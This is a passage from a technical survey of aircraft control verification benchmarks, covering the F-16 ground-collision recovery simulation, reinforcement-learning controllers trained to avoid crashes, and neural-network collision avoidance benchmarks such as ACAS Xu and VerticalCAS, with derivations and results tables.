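The simulated manoeuvre is close to the one Auto GCAS flies, but the simulated system has no terrain map and does not decide when to act. The simulation starts with the aircraft in a dive, and the recovery begins after a delay. In Auto GCAS, the manoeuvre is fixed in advance and the difficult part is deciding when to start it. As an extra challenge, Heidlauf and colleagues suggest a similar problem, which is to compute the boundary, in all 16 variables, between states from which the recovery succeeds and states from which it fails. A controller could then use this boundary to decide when to start the recovery.

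### How much height a pull-up needs

In the benchmark's default dive, the aircraft is at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second (about 370 miles an hour), with nose 72° below the horizon and wings banked 45°. The altitude is realistic, since Popular Science reports that Auto GCAS activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground when it saved two unconscious F-16 pilots in 2020. The benchmark aircraft is sinking at 540 × sin 72°, or about 514 feet per second, so if nobody acts, it hits the ground in seven seconds, well before a pilot who has just passed out would typically wake up.

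A short calculation shows how much of the 3,600 feet the pull-up uses. Let γ be the angle of the flight path below the horizon, and assume that the speed V and the load factor n stay constant. Lift accelerates the aircraft at ng, at right angles to its path. Gravity has a component of g cos γ in the opposite direction, and the difference bends the path upwards:

dγ/dt = −(g/V)(n − cos γ)

Meanwhile the aircraft loses altitude H:

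dH/dt = −V sin γ

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dH/dγ = (V²/g) · sin γ/(n − cos γ)

Since sin γ is the derivative of n − cos γ, the right-hand side integrates to a logarithm. Between a dive angle of γ and level flight, the aircraft loses

ΔH = (V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

For the default dive with n = 5, V²/g is about 9,060 feet and the logarithm is 0.159, so the pull-up needs about 1,440 feet. That leaves 2,160 feet for the delay and the roll, or 4.2 seconds at the initial sink rate. The pull-up takes another five seconds.

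The assumption of constant speed is the weakest part of this calculation. In a 72° dive, gravity can add as much as 31 feet per second to the aircraft's speed every second, and the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. If the delay and roll together take two seconds, the aircraft could enter the pull-up at about 600 feet per second and would then need 1,790 feet instead of 1,440. Including this extra speed but ignoring drag reduces the 4.2 seconds to just under three. The true figure is between the two because drag slows the aircraft, especially during a hard pull.

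The formula also assumes that the aircraft reaches 5 g instantly and stays there, which may not be possible with a real wing at low speed. It assumes that the nose points along the flight path, and it leaves out wind and any turning of the path during the roll.

The pull command, Nz, is offset by 1, so a 5 g pull-up requires entering 4. A programmer who forgets this and enters 5 gets a 6 g pull-up, which needs only 1,170 feet and makes the benchmark easier.

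Two real recoveries provide a rough check on the formula. In 1995, a fault in the research F-16's automatic bombing system sent the aircraft rolling towards the ground. Suplisson reports that Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, in a 13° dive at about 460 knots, and that the aircraft bottomed out at 290 feet. The formula gives a loss of 120 feet, and the actual loss was 130. In 2021, according to Popular Science, the F-22 version took over at 4,520 feet above the Pacific, with the nose 42° down and a speed of about 800 miles an hour. The formula gives a loss of 2,660 feet, and the actual loss was 2,790. Both estimates are slightly low, as expected, because the formula leaves out the roll. But a 5% error in the reported speed would change the estimate by 10%, so the close agreement is partly luck.

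The 1995 case also shows how much a short delay matters. The pilot reacted half a second after Auto GCAS did, while the aircraft was rolling through inverted flight and pulling 5 g. The later analysis found that this delay would have put the bottom of the recovery 185 feet underground.

### The three tiers of test cases

Heidlauf and colleagues group their test cases into three tiers, and each case can use either version of the aerodynamics. The easiest tier has only two variables, airspeed and engine power. A controller sets the throttle in proportion to the speed error and has to bring the speed within 5% of its target inside 60 seconds.

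| Case | Altitude (ft) | Initial speed (ft/s) | Target speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,200–1,220 |
| 1B | 10,000 | 1,100 | 1,200–1,220 |
| 1C | 10,000 | 1,000–1,100 | 1,200–1,220 |
| 1D | 10,000–11,000 | 1,000–1,100 | 1,200–1,220 |
| 1E | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,200–2,220 |
| 1F | 40,000 | 1,000 | 2,200–2,220 |
| 1G | 20,000–40,000 | 1,000 | 2,200–2,220 |
| 1H | 5,000–30,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 |

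Heidlauf and colleagues plot a simulation of case 1E that meets the requirement. The target speed is far outside the range of the engine data, so the result is useful for testing a tool but not for predicting what an F-16 can do.

The middle tier uses the seven-variable model of straight flight. Cases 2A to 2H repeat the engine cases, now with changes in altitude. The tier's other cases test the altitude controller against its g limits.

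| Case | Initial speed (ft/s) | Initial altitude (ft) | Target altitude (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2I | 560 | 550–560 | 500 |
| 2J | 560 | 590–600 | 500–505 |
| 2K | 560–600 | 590–600 | 500–505 |
| 2L | 500–560 | 500–600 | 700–800 |

Cases 2M to 2P repeat these four, but with the angle of attack varying between −0.1 and 0.1 radians and the pitch rate between −0.1 and 0.1 radians per second. Case 2L is the only one of the four in which the aircraft has to climb. The paper prints its initial ranges with the larger number first, so anyone entering them into a tool needs to swap the two numbers.

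The hardest tier uses all 16 variables. Cases 3A to 3P repeat the middle tier, and 3Q to 3Z are the dive recoveries. The dive recoveries mainly require that altitude never falls below zero, with further limits to check that the aircraft stays within the range where the model is valid. Anything a case does not specify keeps its value from the default dive.

| Case | Starting state | Centre of gravity | Aerodynamic coefficients |
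|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q | Altitude 3,600–3,700 ft | ±5% | Normal |
| 3R | As 3Q, with roll 0° to 45° | ±5% | Normal |
| 3S | As 3R, with pitch −108° to −72° | ±5% | Normal |
| 3T | As 3S | ±25% | Normal |
| 3U | Default | ±5% | All six ±40% |
| 3V | As 3R | ±5% | All six ±40% |
| 3W | As 3S | ±5% | All six ±40% |
| 3X | Default | Normal | All six ±40% |
| 3Y | Default | Normal | All six ±45% |
| 3Z | Default | Normal | Three moments ±55% |

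The changes to the starting state in 3Q and 3R should make little difference, since extra altitude and a smaller bank angle both help. The pitch range in 3S is much harder. At −108° the aircraft has pitched past vertical and is partly inverted. If it pulls from there without first rolling upright, the height formula gives a loss of 2,570 feet, which leaves two seconds for the delay and roll instead of four.

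The centre of gravity normally lies at 0.35 of the wing's average front-to-back width, which is 11.3 feet. Changing that 0.35 by 5% moves the centre of gravity about two and a half inches, and the 25% change in 3T moves it about a foot. If it moves back, lift tends to push the nose further up, so the aircraft becomes less stable and the elevator has to deflect further. A rough calculation from the aerodynamic tables suggests that countering a one-foot shift in a 5 g pull-up takes about 10° of the 25° of elevator available.

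Heidlauf and colleagues vary the aerodynamic coefficients because these come from interpolated measurements and change with what the aircraft carries. If lift falls by 40% and the angle of attack stays the same, a 5 g pull-up becomes a 3 g pull-up and needs 2,690 feet. The inner loop would raise the nose further to restore the 5 g, but this takes time and adds drag. Cases 3X to 3Z start from the same state and change only the coefficients, so they show how wrong the aerodynamic data can be before the recovery fails.

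The code applies these changes as multipliers, which cannot alter a value of zero. A range of ±40% covers the 23% difference in lift between the table and polynomial aerodynamics near the trim point. But the tables give a pitching moment of zero there, while the polynomials give a nose-down moment. A proof that covers every multiplier in 3X would therefore not cover the difference between the benchmark's own two models.

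Case 3W varies ten quantities at once: altitude, roll, pitch, the centre of gravity and six coefficients. Simulating a grid with ten values of each would take one processor core about 25 years, even with the fast C++ simulator.

### What the dive tests and what it leaves out

The main requirement in a dive recovery is that the aircraft does not hit the ground. This is a clear criterion, whereas researchers can disagree about whether a controller holds altitude smoothly enough. The aircraft's lowest altitude also shows by how much a flight passed or failed.

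The recovery also takes only about ten seconds, compared with 60 for the engine cases, so simulations take little compute and a computed reachable set has less time to grow. It is still difficult to verify because the aircraft is far from the level flight for which Heidlauf and colleagues tuned the inner loop, and its speed and angle of attack change quickly. The aircraft has to roll and then pull up, which exercises both regulators, and the outer loop switches modes at times that depend on the flight. A tool that works only on smooth equations, or only close to trim, will probably fail here.

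The largest omission is that the main requirement does not penalise needless recoveries. A controller that rolled level and pulled 5 g whenever it was switched on would do well in the benchmark, but fighter pilots would refuse to fly with it. By the 1.5-second standard, Auto GCAS would probably not yet intervene at the benchmark's default start.

The benchmark also simplifies the problem by using flat ground, so the aircraft never has to fly around a hill. Suplisson describes tests in which NASA put a version of Auto GCAS on a small drone that could turn left or right as well as pull straight up. Of its 52 valid recoveries, 50 were turns. The drone made several highly disruptive needless recoveries when the testers disabled the turns, but none when the turns were enabled.

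Besides the missing actuators, Heidlauf and colleagues name sensor models as a possible addition, since the benchmark's controller always receives the exact altitude and attitude. The benchmark also has no model of the pilot. Its state machine returns control once the nose is above the horizon, roughly ten seconds after the start, but a pilot who passed out as the dive began would, on average, need another 17 seconds before they could fly.

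## Putting a learned controller into the F-16 benchmark

Heidlauf and colleagues' F-16 benchmark has no learned component. Its inner loop is a linear-quadratic regulator, and its dive recovery is a hand-written state machine. Much of the later work on the simulator is about neural networks, but anyone verifying a learned F-16 controller has to supply one. Two papers with results "on the F-16" may therefore be about very different controllers.

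### Where a network can go

A network can replace the inner loop and move the control surfaces itself, but it then has to stabilise the aircraft as well as fly the manoeuvre. If it runs at every 0.01-second step, a 15-second flight contains 1,500 evaluations of the network. A tool that computes reachable sets has to bound the output each time, and every bound adds some overestimation. Removing the three integrators leaves 13 variables, which simplifies the analysis only slightly. The lack of actuator models also matters more here, because a network could move the elevator from one limit to the other in a single step.

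The more cautious design keeps the inner loop and lets the network choose the four commands that the outer loop normally sends. All 16 variables remain, but the network can run less often. At 20 evaluations a second, the same flight needs only 300. Dawson and Fan changed the original even less, adding a network to the scripted recovery.

A network could also trigger the recovery and leave the recovery itself to the script. This design is the closest match to the hard part of Auto GCAS. The network would be easy to check if somebody had already computed the set of states from which the scripted recovery succeeds. Verification would then involve checking that the network triggers the recovery before the aircraft can leave that set, and does not trigger it when there is plenty of time left. Most of the difficulty is in computing the set in 16 variables, which Heidlauf and colleagues left as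 an open challenge.

### Descending without crashing

In *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, So and Fan (2023) trained a network that supplies the four commands. It had to bring the F-16 down to a very low altitude and hold it there without hitting the ground. They call this a stabilise-avoid problem. Given a goal set and a set of states to avoid, the task is to find the controller that succeeds from as many starting states as possible.

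Stabilising at a target is stricter than reaching it, because the system must also stay there. In an example from So and Fan, a point moves along a line with limited acceleration. The controller that gets the point to the target soonest makes it arrive at speed, overshoot, and swing back and forth through the target forever. Similarly, an aircraft that dives through 100 feet has reached that altitude without stabilising there.

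They write the task as a constrained optimal control problem:

minimise Σ l(x_k), subject to h(x_k) ≤ 0 at every step k

Here x_k is the state at step k. The cost l is zero inside the goal set and positive outside it, so an aircraft that never settles in the goal set keeps accumulating cost. The function h is positive exactly in the states to avoid.

Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error over many simulated flights, and it normally maximises a single score. The usual way to include a constraint is to subtract a penalty, λ times the amount of violation, from that score. If λ is too small, a controller that crashes can still get the best score. If it is too large, the penalty outweighs everything else in the score. Some methods tune λ automatically by raising it as long as any flight breaks a constraint. But no controller can save an aircraft that starts 50 feet above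 the ground in a vertical dive. If training includes such starts, violations never stop and λ keeps growing until training becomes unstable or λ hits a cap.

### The epigraph form

So and Fan avoid λ with a standard trick from optimisation. The epigraph of a function is the region on and above its graph, and the trick is to search for the lowest point z in that region instead of minimising the function directly:

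minimise z, subject to min over controllers of max{ max_k h(x_k), Σ l(x_k) − z } ≤ 0

The number z is an upper limit on the total cost. Suppose the aircraft has only two options from some starting state. A fast descent costs 2 but clips the ground, with a worst h of 0.1. A gentle descent costs 5 and stays clear, with a worst h of −0.2.

- With a budget of 1, the fast descent scores max(0.1, 1) = 1 and the gentle one max(−0.2, 4) = 4. The inner problem picks the fast one, because cost dominates.
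- With a budget of 4, the scores are 0.1 and 1. The fast descent still wins, but its score is above zero, so the constraint on z fails.
- With a budget of 5, the scores are 0.1 and 0. The gentle descent wins and the constraint holds.

The smallest workable budget z is 5, the lowest cost of any safe option. If no option is safe from the starting state, no budget works. This doesn't harm training, because z is subtracted inside the maximum, so, unlike λ, it never scales up the gradients.

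The inner problem can be solved one step at a time. If V(x, z) is the best achievable score from state x with budget z, then

V(x, z) = min over commands of max{ h(x), V(x′, z − l(x)) }

where x′ is the next state. Each step spends part of the budget.

Training has two stages. In the first, So and Fan fly the simulator from random starts with random budgets, and use a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a controller π(x, z) and an estimate of V. The controller picks its commands partly at random during training to explore, but afterwards they keep only its most likely command. In the second stage, they take many random states, repeatedly halve an interval to find the smallest budget with V ≤ 0 for each state, and train another network, z\*(x), to predict that budget. The finished controller is π(x, z\*(x)). Verifying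 it requires analysing two networks in sequence, because the output of z\* is an input to π.

### The F-16 task and its results

The simulated F-16 must stay inside a northbound corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high, and settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground. The state has 17 variables by So and Fan's count, the benchmark's 16 plus a flag that drops to zero when the angle of attack or sideslip leaves the aerodynamic tables or the pitch angle passes vertical. Leaving these limits stops the simulation and counts as a violation.

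This is a different test from the benchmark's dive recovery, which by default starts at 3,600 feet, far above the corridor's ceiling. The command limits also differ. So and Fan allow Nz commands from −10 to 15, whereas Bak's Python version stops with an error outside −1 to 6. So and Fan's list of constraints has no limit on load factor. At 540 feet per second, the simulated wing can produce about 11 g before it reaches the edge of the data, so a flight could count as safe at loads beyond the 9 g limit.

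They compared their method with plain PPO at three penalty weights and with CPPO, which tunes λ automatically. A flight counts as stabilised if it is in the target band for the last 50 steps (2.5 seconds).

| Controller | Met all constraints | Stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| CPPO | 82.7% | 1.2% |
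| Epigraph, fixed z = 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Epigraph, fixed z = 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| Epigraph, learned z\* | 82.3% | 84.3% |

PPO without a penalty settled at the right altitude in most flights but broke a constraint in every flight. Its cost depends only on altitude, so training did not penalise it for leaving the space between the walls. CPPO was about as safe as the epigraph method but almost never reached the target. The epigraph controller also almost never reached the target when given a large fixed budget, because it then mostly maximises its margin from the constraints, and the target band is close to the ground.

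Learning z\* added only three percentage points of safety over a fixed budget of zero, so most of the advantage over the penalty methods comes from the first stage. Robohub reported that the technique flew the jet through the corridor "without crashing into the ground", but 17.7% of test flights broke a constraint. Some of those violations may have involved a wall or the ceiling rather than the ground.

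So and Fan say their method does not account for errors in the aircraft model, so a natural next test would be the benchmark's cases with aerodynamic coefficients changed by 40%.

### Starts that no controller can save

Some of the nearly 18% of flights outside the 82.3% may have been impossible to save from the start, so that share may overstate the controller's failure rate. So and Fan drew their starting states from what they call a crude box, because nobody knows which states of the F-16 are savable.

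A rough calculation suggests how easily a box can include hopeless starts. Take an aircraft in the middle of the corridor, in level flight at 540 feet per second but heading 45° away from north. To turn parallel to the wall within 200 feet of sideways movement, it needs a turn radius of about 680 feet, which requires 13 g. Or take the benchmark's default dive, 72° nose-down at the same speed. Even with wings level and an immediate 9 g pull-up, the height formula gives a loss of about 750 feet, so a start at 700 feet probably ends in the ground whatever the controller does. (It is not a strict bound, because drag slows the aircraft and tightens the arc.)

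If a safety requirement covers initial states from which no controller can avoid a crash, it is false for every controller. A proof is then impossible, and a search for failures will return crashes that no engineer can fix. Including these states also makes safety rates hard to compare between papers, since a wider box of initial states lowers every controller's score.

So and Fan's table narrows the uncertainty slightly. Their simulator is deterministic, so one safe flight shows that its start was savable. The controller with z = 1.8 kept 85.6% of flights safe. If all the controllers flew from the same starts, the final controller failed from a savable start in at least 3.3% of all flights, which So and Fan attribute to errors in the network for z\*. The 14.4% of flights that the z = 1.8 controller did not keep safe could be due to unsavable starts, training failures, or both. In the one-dimensional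 task, where So and Fan could work out the savable starts and sampled only those, the method kept every flight safe and stabilised it. This is only weak evidence that unsavable starts explain part of the shortfall, because that task is far easier.

### Training when the savable starts are unknown

Two of the same researchers have since worked on this problem directly, again using the F-16 model. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a single controller while searching for the largest set of conditions from which it can stay safe. A condition can include the starting state, the aircraft's dynamics and the definition of failure. The controller no longer has to reach a goal and only has to avoid certain states.

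Starting conditions from which no controller can succeed cause trouble for both standard ways of training. Reinforcement learning usually optimises the average over random starts, so rare starts have little effect on what the controller learns. In one toy task, 90% of starts are easy, 9.99% are impossible and 0.01% are hard but savable. A controller that always fails on the hard starts still succeeds on 99.99% of the savable ones. Training against the worst case has a different problem. If an adversary may pick any start, it picks an impossible one, and every controller gets the same score, so training has no basis for improving the controller.

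Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, relies on an asymmetry. A safe flight shows that its start is savable, but a crash shows only that the current controller failed. So they keep a list of every start that has ever produced a safe flight, and train a classifier on a mixture of that list and recent flights. For a start θ, the ideal classifier's output is

q(θ) = [α·p(θ) + (1 − α)·s(θ)·ρ(θ)] / [α·p(θ) + (1 − α)·ρ(θ)]

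where p is the density of starts on the list, ρ the density of starts in recent flights, s the chance that the current controller survives from θ, and α the share of the mixture that comes from the list. A hopeless start is never on the list and nobody survives from it, so q is zero. A start that an earlier version of the controller survived, but the current one always loses, gets q = 0.5 if α is 0.5 and the two densities are equal. The classifier therefore remembers past successes. The guarantee that it never calls a hopeless start savable applies to this ideal formula, and a trained network only approximates it.

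Training then uses the classifier to choose starting states. In the experiments, 88% of training starts came from those classified as unsavable, 10% from a list of savable starts from which the controller was likely to fail, and 2% from the original distribution. The first share is deliberately large because that group also contains savable starts that nobody has solved yet. However, truly unsavable starts never leave the group and keep using up simulation time.

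Practising mostly on unsolved starts may have another benefit, because it should keep some failures in the training data. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, prove that a bound on the error in estimating which states are savable grows as violations become rarer in that data. A controller that gets safer thus produces worse data about the boundary between savable and unsavable states.

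The F-16 task in this work is formation flying and does not involve the ground. A lead aircraft flies in a circle, and the learned controller flies a chase aircraft that must stay 500 to 1,000 feet away and between 30° and 45° off the lead's axis. The combined system has 36 variables: 16 for each aircraft and four for the lead's guidance. The network controls the stick but not the throttle, which So and colleagues fix at 0.4 for the chase aircraft and 0.28 for the lead. Because of its higher throttle setting, the chase aircraft will overtake the lead unless the network uses up the extra energy.

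They compared their method with eight others, measuring safety only over starting states from which at least one method had kept the system safe in any training run. By this measure, their controller's safety rate was close to 100% in every task, including the F-16 task. When only one method could keep the F-16 safe from a given starting state, it was almost always theirs. The abstract's figure of over 50% more coverage of difficult starting states than the best existing method comes from tasks in a different simulator, MuJoCo.

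This way of counting is fairer than a raw safety rate. It would raise the 82.3% in So and Fan's table to at most 96%, again assuming the same starts. But it leaves out any savable start that no method saves, so a score near 100% means that no rival did better, and there may still be many avoidable crashes. A start also counts as "saved" if the aircraft survives a simulation of at most 1,000 steps, although the stated goal is to stay safe forever.

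For verification, the list of saved starts is probably more useful than the classifier, because anyone can rerun a flight on the list and confirm that its start belongs in the initial set. But the list contains only separate points, so anyone using a tool that needs a continuous region would have to guess whether the starts between them also belong.

### Other environments and controllers

The Air Force Research Laboratory has published its own training environments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*, Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers need common environments because small differences in rewards or available actions can drastically change how hard a task is. The wide gap between the Nz limits in So and Fan's work and those in the Python simulator illustrates the problem.

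Their code, *SafeRL*, has one aircraft task and one spacecraft task, each in two and three dimensions. In the aircraft task, a wingman has to enter a region defined relative to a lead aircraft and remain there. The two-dimensional version uses a Dubins model, so it is much easier to analyse than the F-16 formation task but much less realistic. In the spacecraft task, a craft with one-newton thrusters must dock with another and keep its relative speed within a safe limit when close. According to the code's page, the three-dimensional docking task does not yet train successfully. Both tasks support run-time assurance, so a researcher can train a network with or without it.

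The laboratory's later package, *safe-autonomy-sims*, describes only spacecraft docking and inspection, so anyone who wants a learned aircraft controller from this family has to use the older code.

JSBSim simulates flight more realistically. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco (2026) built a framework for comparing learning algorithms on several tasks, some of them in JSBSim. In one JSBSim task, an aircraft must reach a random point while staying within a band of safe altitudes. A flight fails if it leaves the band or runs out of time. A verification study would need to count these failures separately, because only the first is unsafe.

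Some recent designs give the network a smaller role than any of the F-16 controllers do. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) keep a conventional controller for a small drone and use a network to correct for errors in its aerodynamic model. The network outputs 12 rates that adjust 12 estimates of the model's error, and it does not command the control surfaces. Fixed bounds keep the estimates from drifting, and a separate filter overrides commands that would break limits on attitude or rotation.

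This limits the damage a bad network can do but doesn't make the closed loop simple to verify. A verification tool would have to track the 12 estimates as extra state variables, plus 120 remembered values, because the network also receives its three previous sets of observations, each with 40 numbers. Raguse and colleagues report one simulated scenario, which is enough to demonstrate the idea but not to give a failure rate. In that scenario, the conventional controller alone followed its pitch commands poorly and exceeded its bank limit, while the full system tracked well and stayed within its limits.

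## Test cases built around a neural network

Several aircraft benchmarks include a trained network, so all users verify the same controller. They cover collision avoidance, attitude control and taxiing, and most use plant models far simpler than the F-16 model. The networks in the best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, were originally trained to reduce the memory that the collision avoidance system needed.

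### ACAS Xu

ACAS X is a family of systems that recommend a manoeuvre when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, recommends climbs and descents. ACAS Xu, for drones, recommends turns. It flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. Once a second, ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5° per second), or a strong turn left or right (3° per second).

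Nobody wrote rules for choosing between these. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the designers gave every advisory a score in every situation, using

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the state of the encounter, a is an advisory, and T is the probability that the next state is s′. The reward R is negative for near collisions and needless alerts, and γ discounts later rewards. A computer starts with all scores at zero and repeats this update until the scores settle. In flight, the system looks up the current state and gives the advisory with the highest score.

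The state has seven variables:

- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the intruder's bearing θ
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own
- the speeds of the two aircraft
- the time τ until they are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid switching back and forth

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table has 120 million states, with five scores each. It takes up over 2 GB, even after the designers reduced it by a factor of 180. Modern computers can easily store this much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on existing hardware, and they considered 120 MB small enough.

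A neural network was trained to reproduce the table's scores for each advisory. Its training added a penalty to the ordinary squared error for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, because a tiny error that swaps the two best advisories does more harm than a larger one that leaves their order unchanged. With this penalty, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% with squared error alone. The network took up 2.4 MB and disagreed with the table in 2% of states, while decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed in over 6%.

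However, the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the two were about equally safe, with a near mid-air collision (NMAC) probability of 1.451 in 10,000 for the final networks and 1.472 in 10,000 for the table.

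The networks that most researchers test are a slightly different set. According to Ladner and colleagues, each has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. All 45 together have about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB at four bytes each, though other papers give 3 MB or 5 MB. Julian and Kochenderfer describe them as prototypes trained on an early version of the table, so a failure found in them is weak evidence about the system that now flies. These networks give the advisory with the lowest output, whereas the original table uses the highest score, and this difference can cause programming errors.

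ACAS Xu supplies 186 problems in VNN-COMP, the competition for networks in open loop. Four properties apply to all 45 networks, and six others apply to one network each. A typical property is that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks, because a network could satisfy all of them and still steer two aircraft toward a collision over a minute.

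### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Checking for collisions requires a model of the aircraft as well as the networks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) models two aircraft at the same altitude. With τ fixed at zero, the controller uses only five of its 45 networks. The aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second. The encounter begins when they are 8,000 feet apart, the assumed range of the sensors, and the controller fails if they come within 500 feet of each other.

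From some of these starting positions, probably no controller can keep the aircraft far enough apart. In a head-on encounter, the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second, which leaves about six seconds before they meet. In this model, each command takes effect one second after it is computed. If the aircraft begins a strong turn after one second and holds it, it passes the intruder at about 485 feet, slightly closer than the limit allows. No controller restricted to these five advisories can do better.

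Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, avoid this by starting the aircraft at least 60,760 feet apart, the edge of the region in which the system is active. Two aircraft flying head-on at the highest speeds allowed would take 25 seconds to meet from that distance. The paper proposes eight cases that vary progressively more of the starting conditions, and reports a million random simulations of each with an intruder that flies straight.

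| Case | What varies | Collisions per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder's position | 2,333 |
| T2 | Both speeds | 5,963 |
| T3 | Intruder's heading | 2,258 |
| T4 | Intruder's position and heading | 687 |
| T5 | Intruder's position and speed | 258 |
| T6 | Both speeds, intruder's heading | 22 |
| T7 | Intruder's position, both speeds | 4 |
| T8 | All of these | 8 |

(The paper labels its figures both as percentages and as collisions per million. They must be percentages, since the other reading would give fractions of a collision, and the table above converts them.)

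The broader cases have fewer collisions, probably because two aircraft on random courses rarely meet. They are still harder to prove safe, since a proof has to cover every starting state. Sheikhi and Bak thought the tools available in 2023 could not verify T8.

The collisions in T1 look avoidable. The intruder flies at about 1,020 feet per second and the other aircraft at only 110, but the slower aircraft has nearly a minute to move 500 feet out of the way, enough time to fly about 6,000 feet. The networks also do worse when the intruder holds a constant turn, which in T8 raises the number of collisions from 8 per million to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn.

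Further variants add position errors of 100 feet, turns that are slightly too fast or too slow, and delays of up to a quarter of a second. In another variant, the intruder can manoeuvre freely. No controller can prevent a collision if the intruder is faster than the other aircraft and turns towards it every second, so this variant only makes sense with a slower intruder.

The benchmark comes with two plants. The simple one is a Dubins aircraft, which has a position and a heading and turns at exactly the commanded rate. If u is the turn rate and the two components of velocity replace the heading, its equations are

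dx/dt = vx, dy/dt = vy, dvx/dt = −u·vy, dvy/dt = u·vx

During each second u is constant, so the equations are linear and reachability tools can handle them efficiently. But the networks take distances and angles as inputs instead of coordinates, and that conversion is not linear. The paper's formula for the intruder's bearing lacks a factor of 2, so an implementation that copies it would place an intruder directly to the left at 45° instead of 90°.

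The other plant uses two simulated F-16s with 16 variables each. Sheikhi and Bak convert each advisory into a bank angle that they found by experiment. In a level turn, the turn rate is g·tan φ/V, so the right bank angle φ depends on the airspeed V. A bank of 41° gives a strong turn at 540 feet per second but little more than a weak one at 1,000. The Dubins model also leaves out the time the aircraft needs to roll. The collision counts in the table come from the Dubins version.

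### VerticalCAS

Parts of ACAS X were still under development and not public when Julian and Kochenderfer wrote their paper, so they built two open systems inspired by early versions of it. HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories like ACAS Xu, but at fixed speeds, and uses 40 networks. VerticalCAS gives pilots advisories on how to climb or descend, and is now a regular test case in ARCH-COMP, the competition for verifying closed-loop systems.

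VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each has three inputs:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft
- ḣ, the aircraft's own climb rate
- τ, here the time until the two are no longer separated horizontally

The nine outputs are scores for the nine possible advisories. The original networks have five hidden layers of 25 neurons each, though Sasaki and colleagues give 20 neurons per layer for the ARCH version. Julian and Kochenderfer report that the networks cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Part of that saving comes from assuming that the intruder flies level, so the networks cover only one of the table's 39 intruder climb rates. A table for level intruders alone would take about 32 MB, which is about 300 times the size of the networks, while the full table is about 12,000 times their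 size.

| Advisory | Meaning | Pilot's acceleration in the ARCH version |
|---|---|---|
| COC | Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| DNC | Do not climb | −g/3 to −g/4 |
| DND | Do not descend | g/4 to g/3 |
| DES1500 | Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3 to −g/4 |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4 to g/3 |
| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | g/3 |
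| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | −g/3 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | g/3 |

Where the table gives a range, the pilot picks either end or the midpoint. A pilot who already complies with a repeated advisory stops accelerating. Some tools can't analyze every possible choice, so the competition lets them assume that the pilot always picks the midpoint, or always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

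After each second, the state changes as follows, with ḧ for the pilot's acceleration:

h ← h − ḣ − ½ḧ

ḣ ← ḣ + ḧ

τ ← max(0, τ − 1)

The 2026 competition report has two errors here. It prints the update for τ with a plus sign, although its text describes τ as falling by one each second. With the plus sign, the networks would receive inputs for an intruder that keeps getting further away. The report also gives the advisories' climb rates in feet per second, which would make a climb rate of 1,500 faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer's paper gives the rates in feet per minute, so 1,500 is 25 feet per second. In code that uses the wrong unit, an aircraft accelerating at g/3 would gain only 107 feet per second in ten seconds, so it would never comply with a 1,500 feet per second advisory and would keep accelerating.

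In the ARCH version, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and τ is 25 seconds. The two altitudes must differ by more than 100 feet after each of the first ten seconds.

This requirement is stricter than avoiding a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which occurs only if the aircraft are also within 500 feet of each other horizontally. After ten seconds, the intruder is still 15 seconds away, so an aircraft that descended quickly through the intruder's altitude and continued down would fail the benchmark without being in danger.

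It is also impossible to meet from some of the starts. If the aircraft descends at v and the pilot pulls up at a constant acceleration a, the gap after t seconds is

gap = 129 − vt + ½at²

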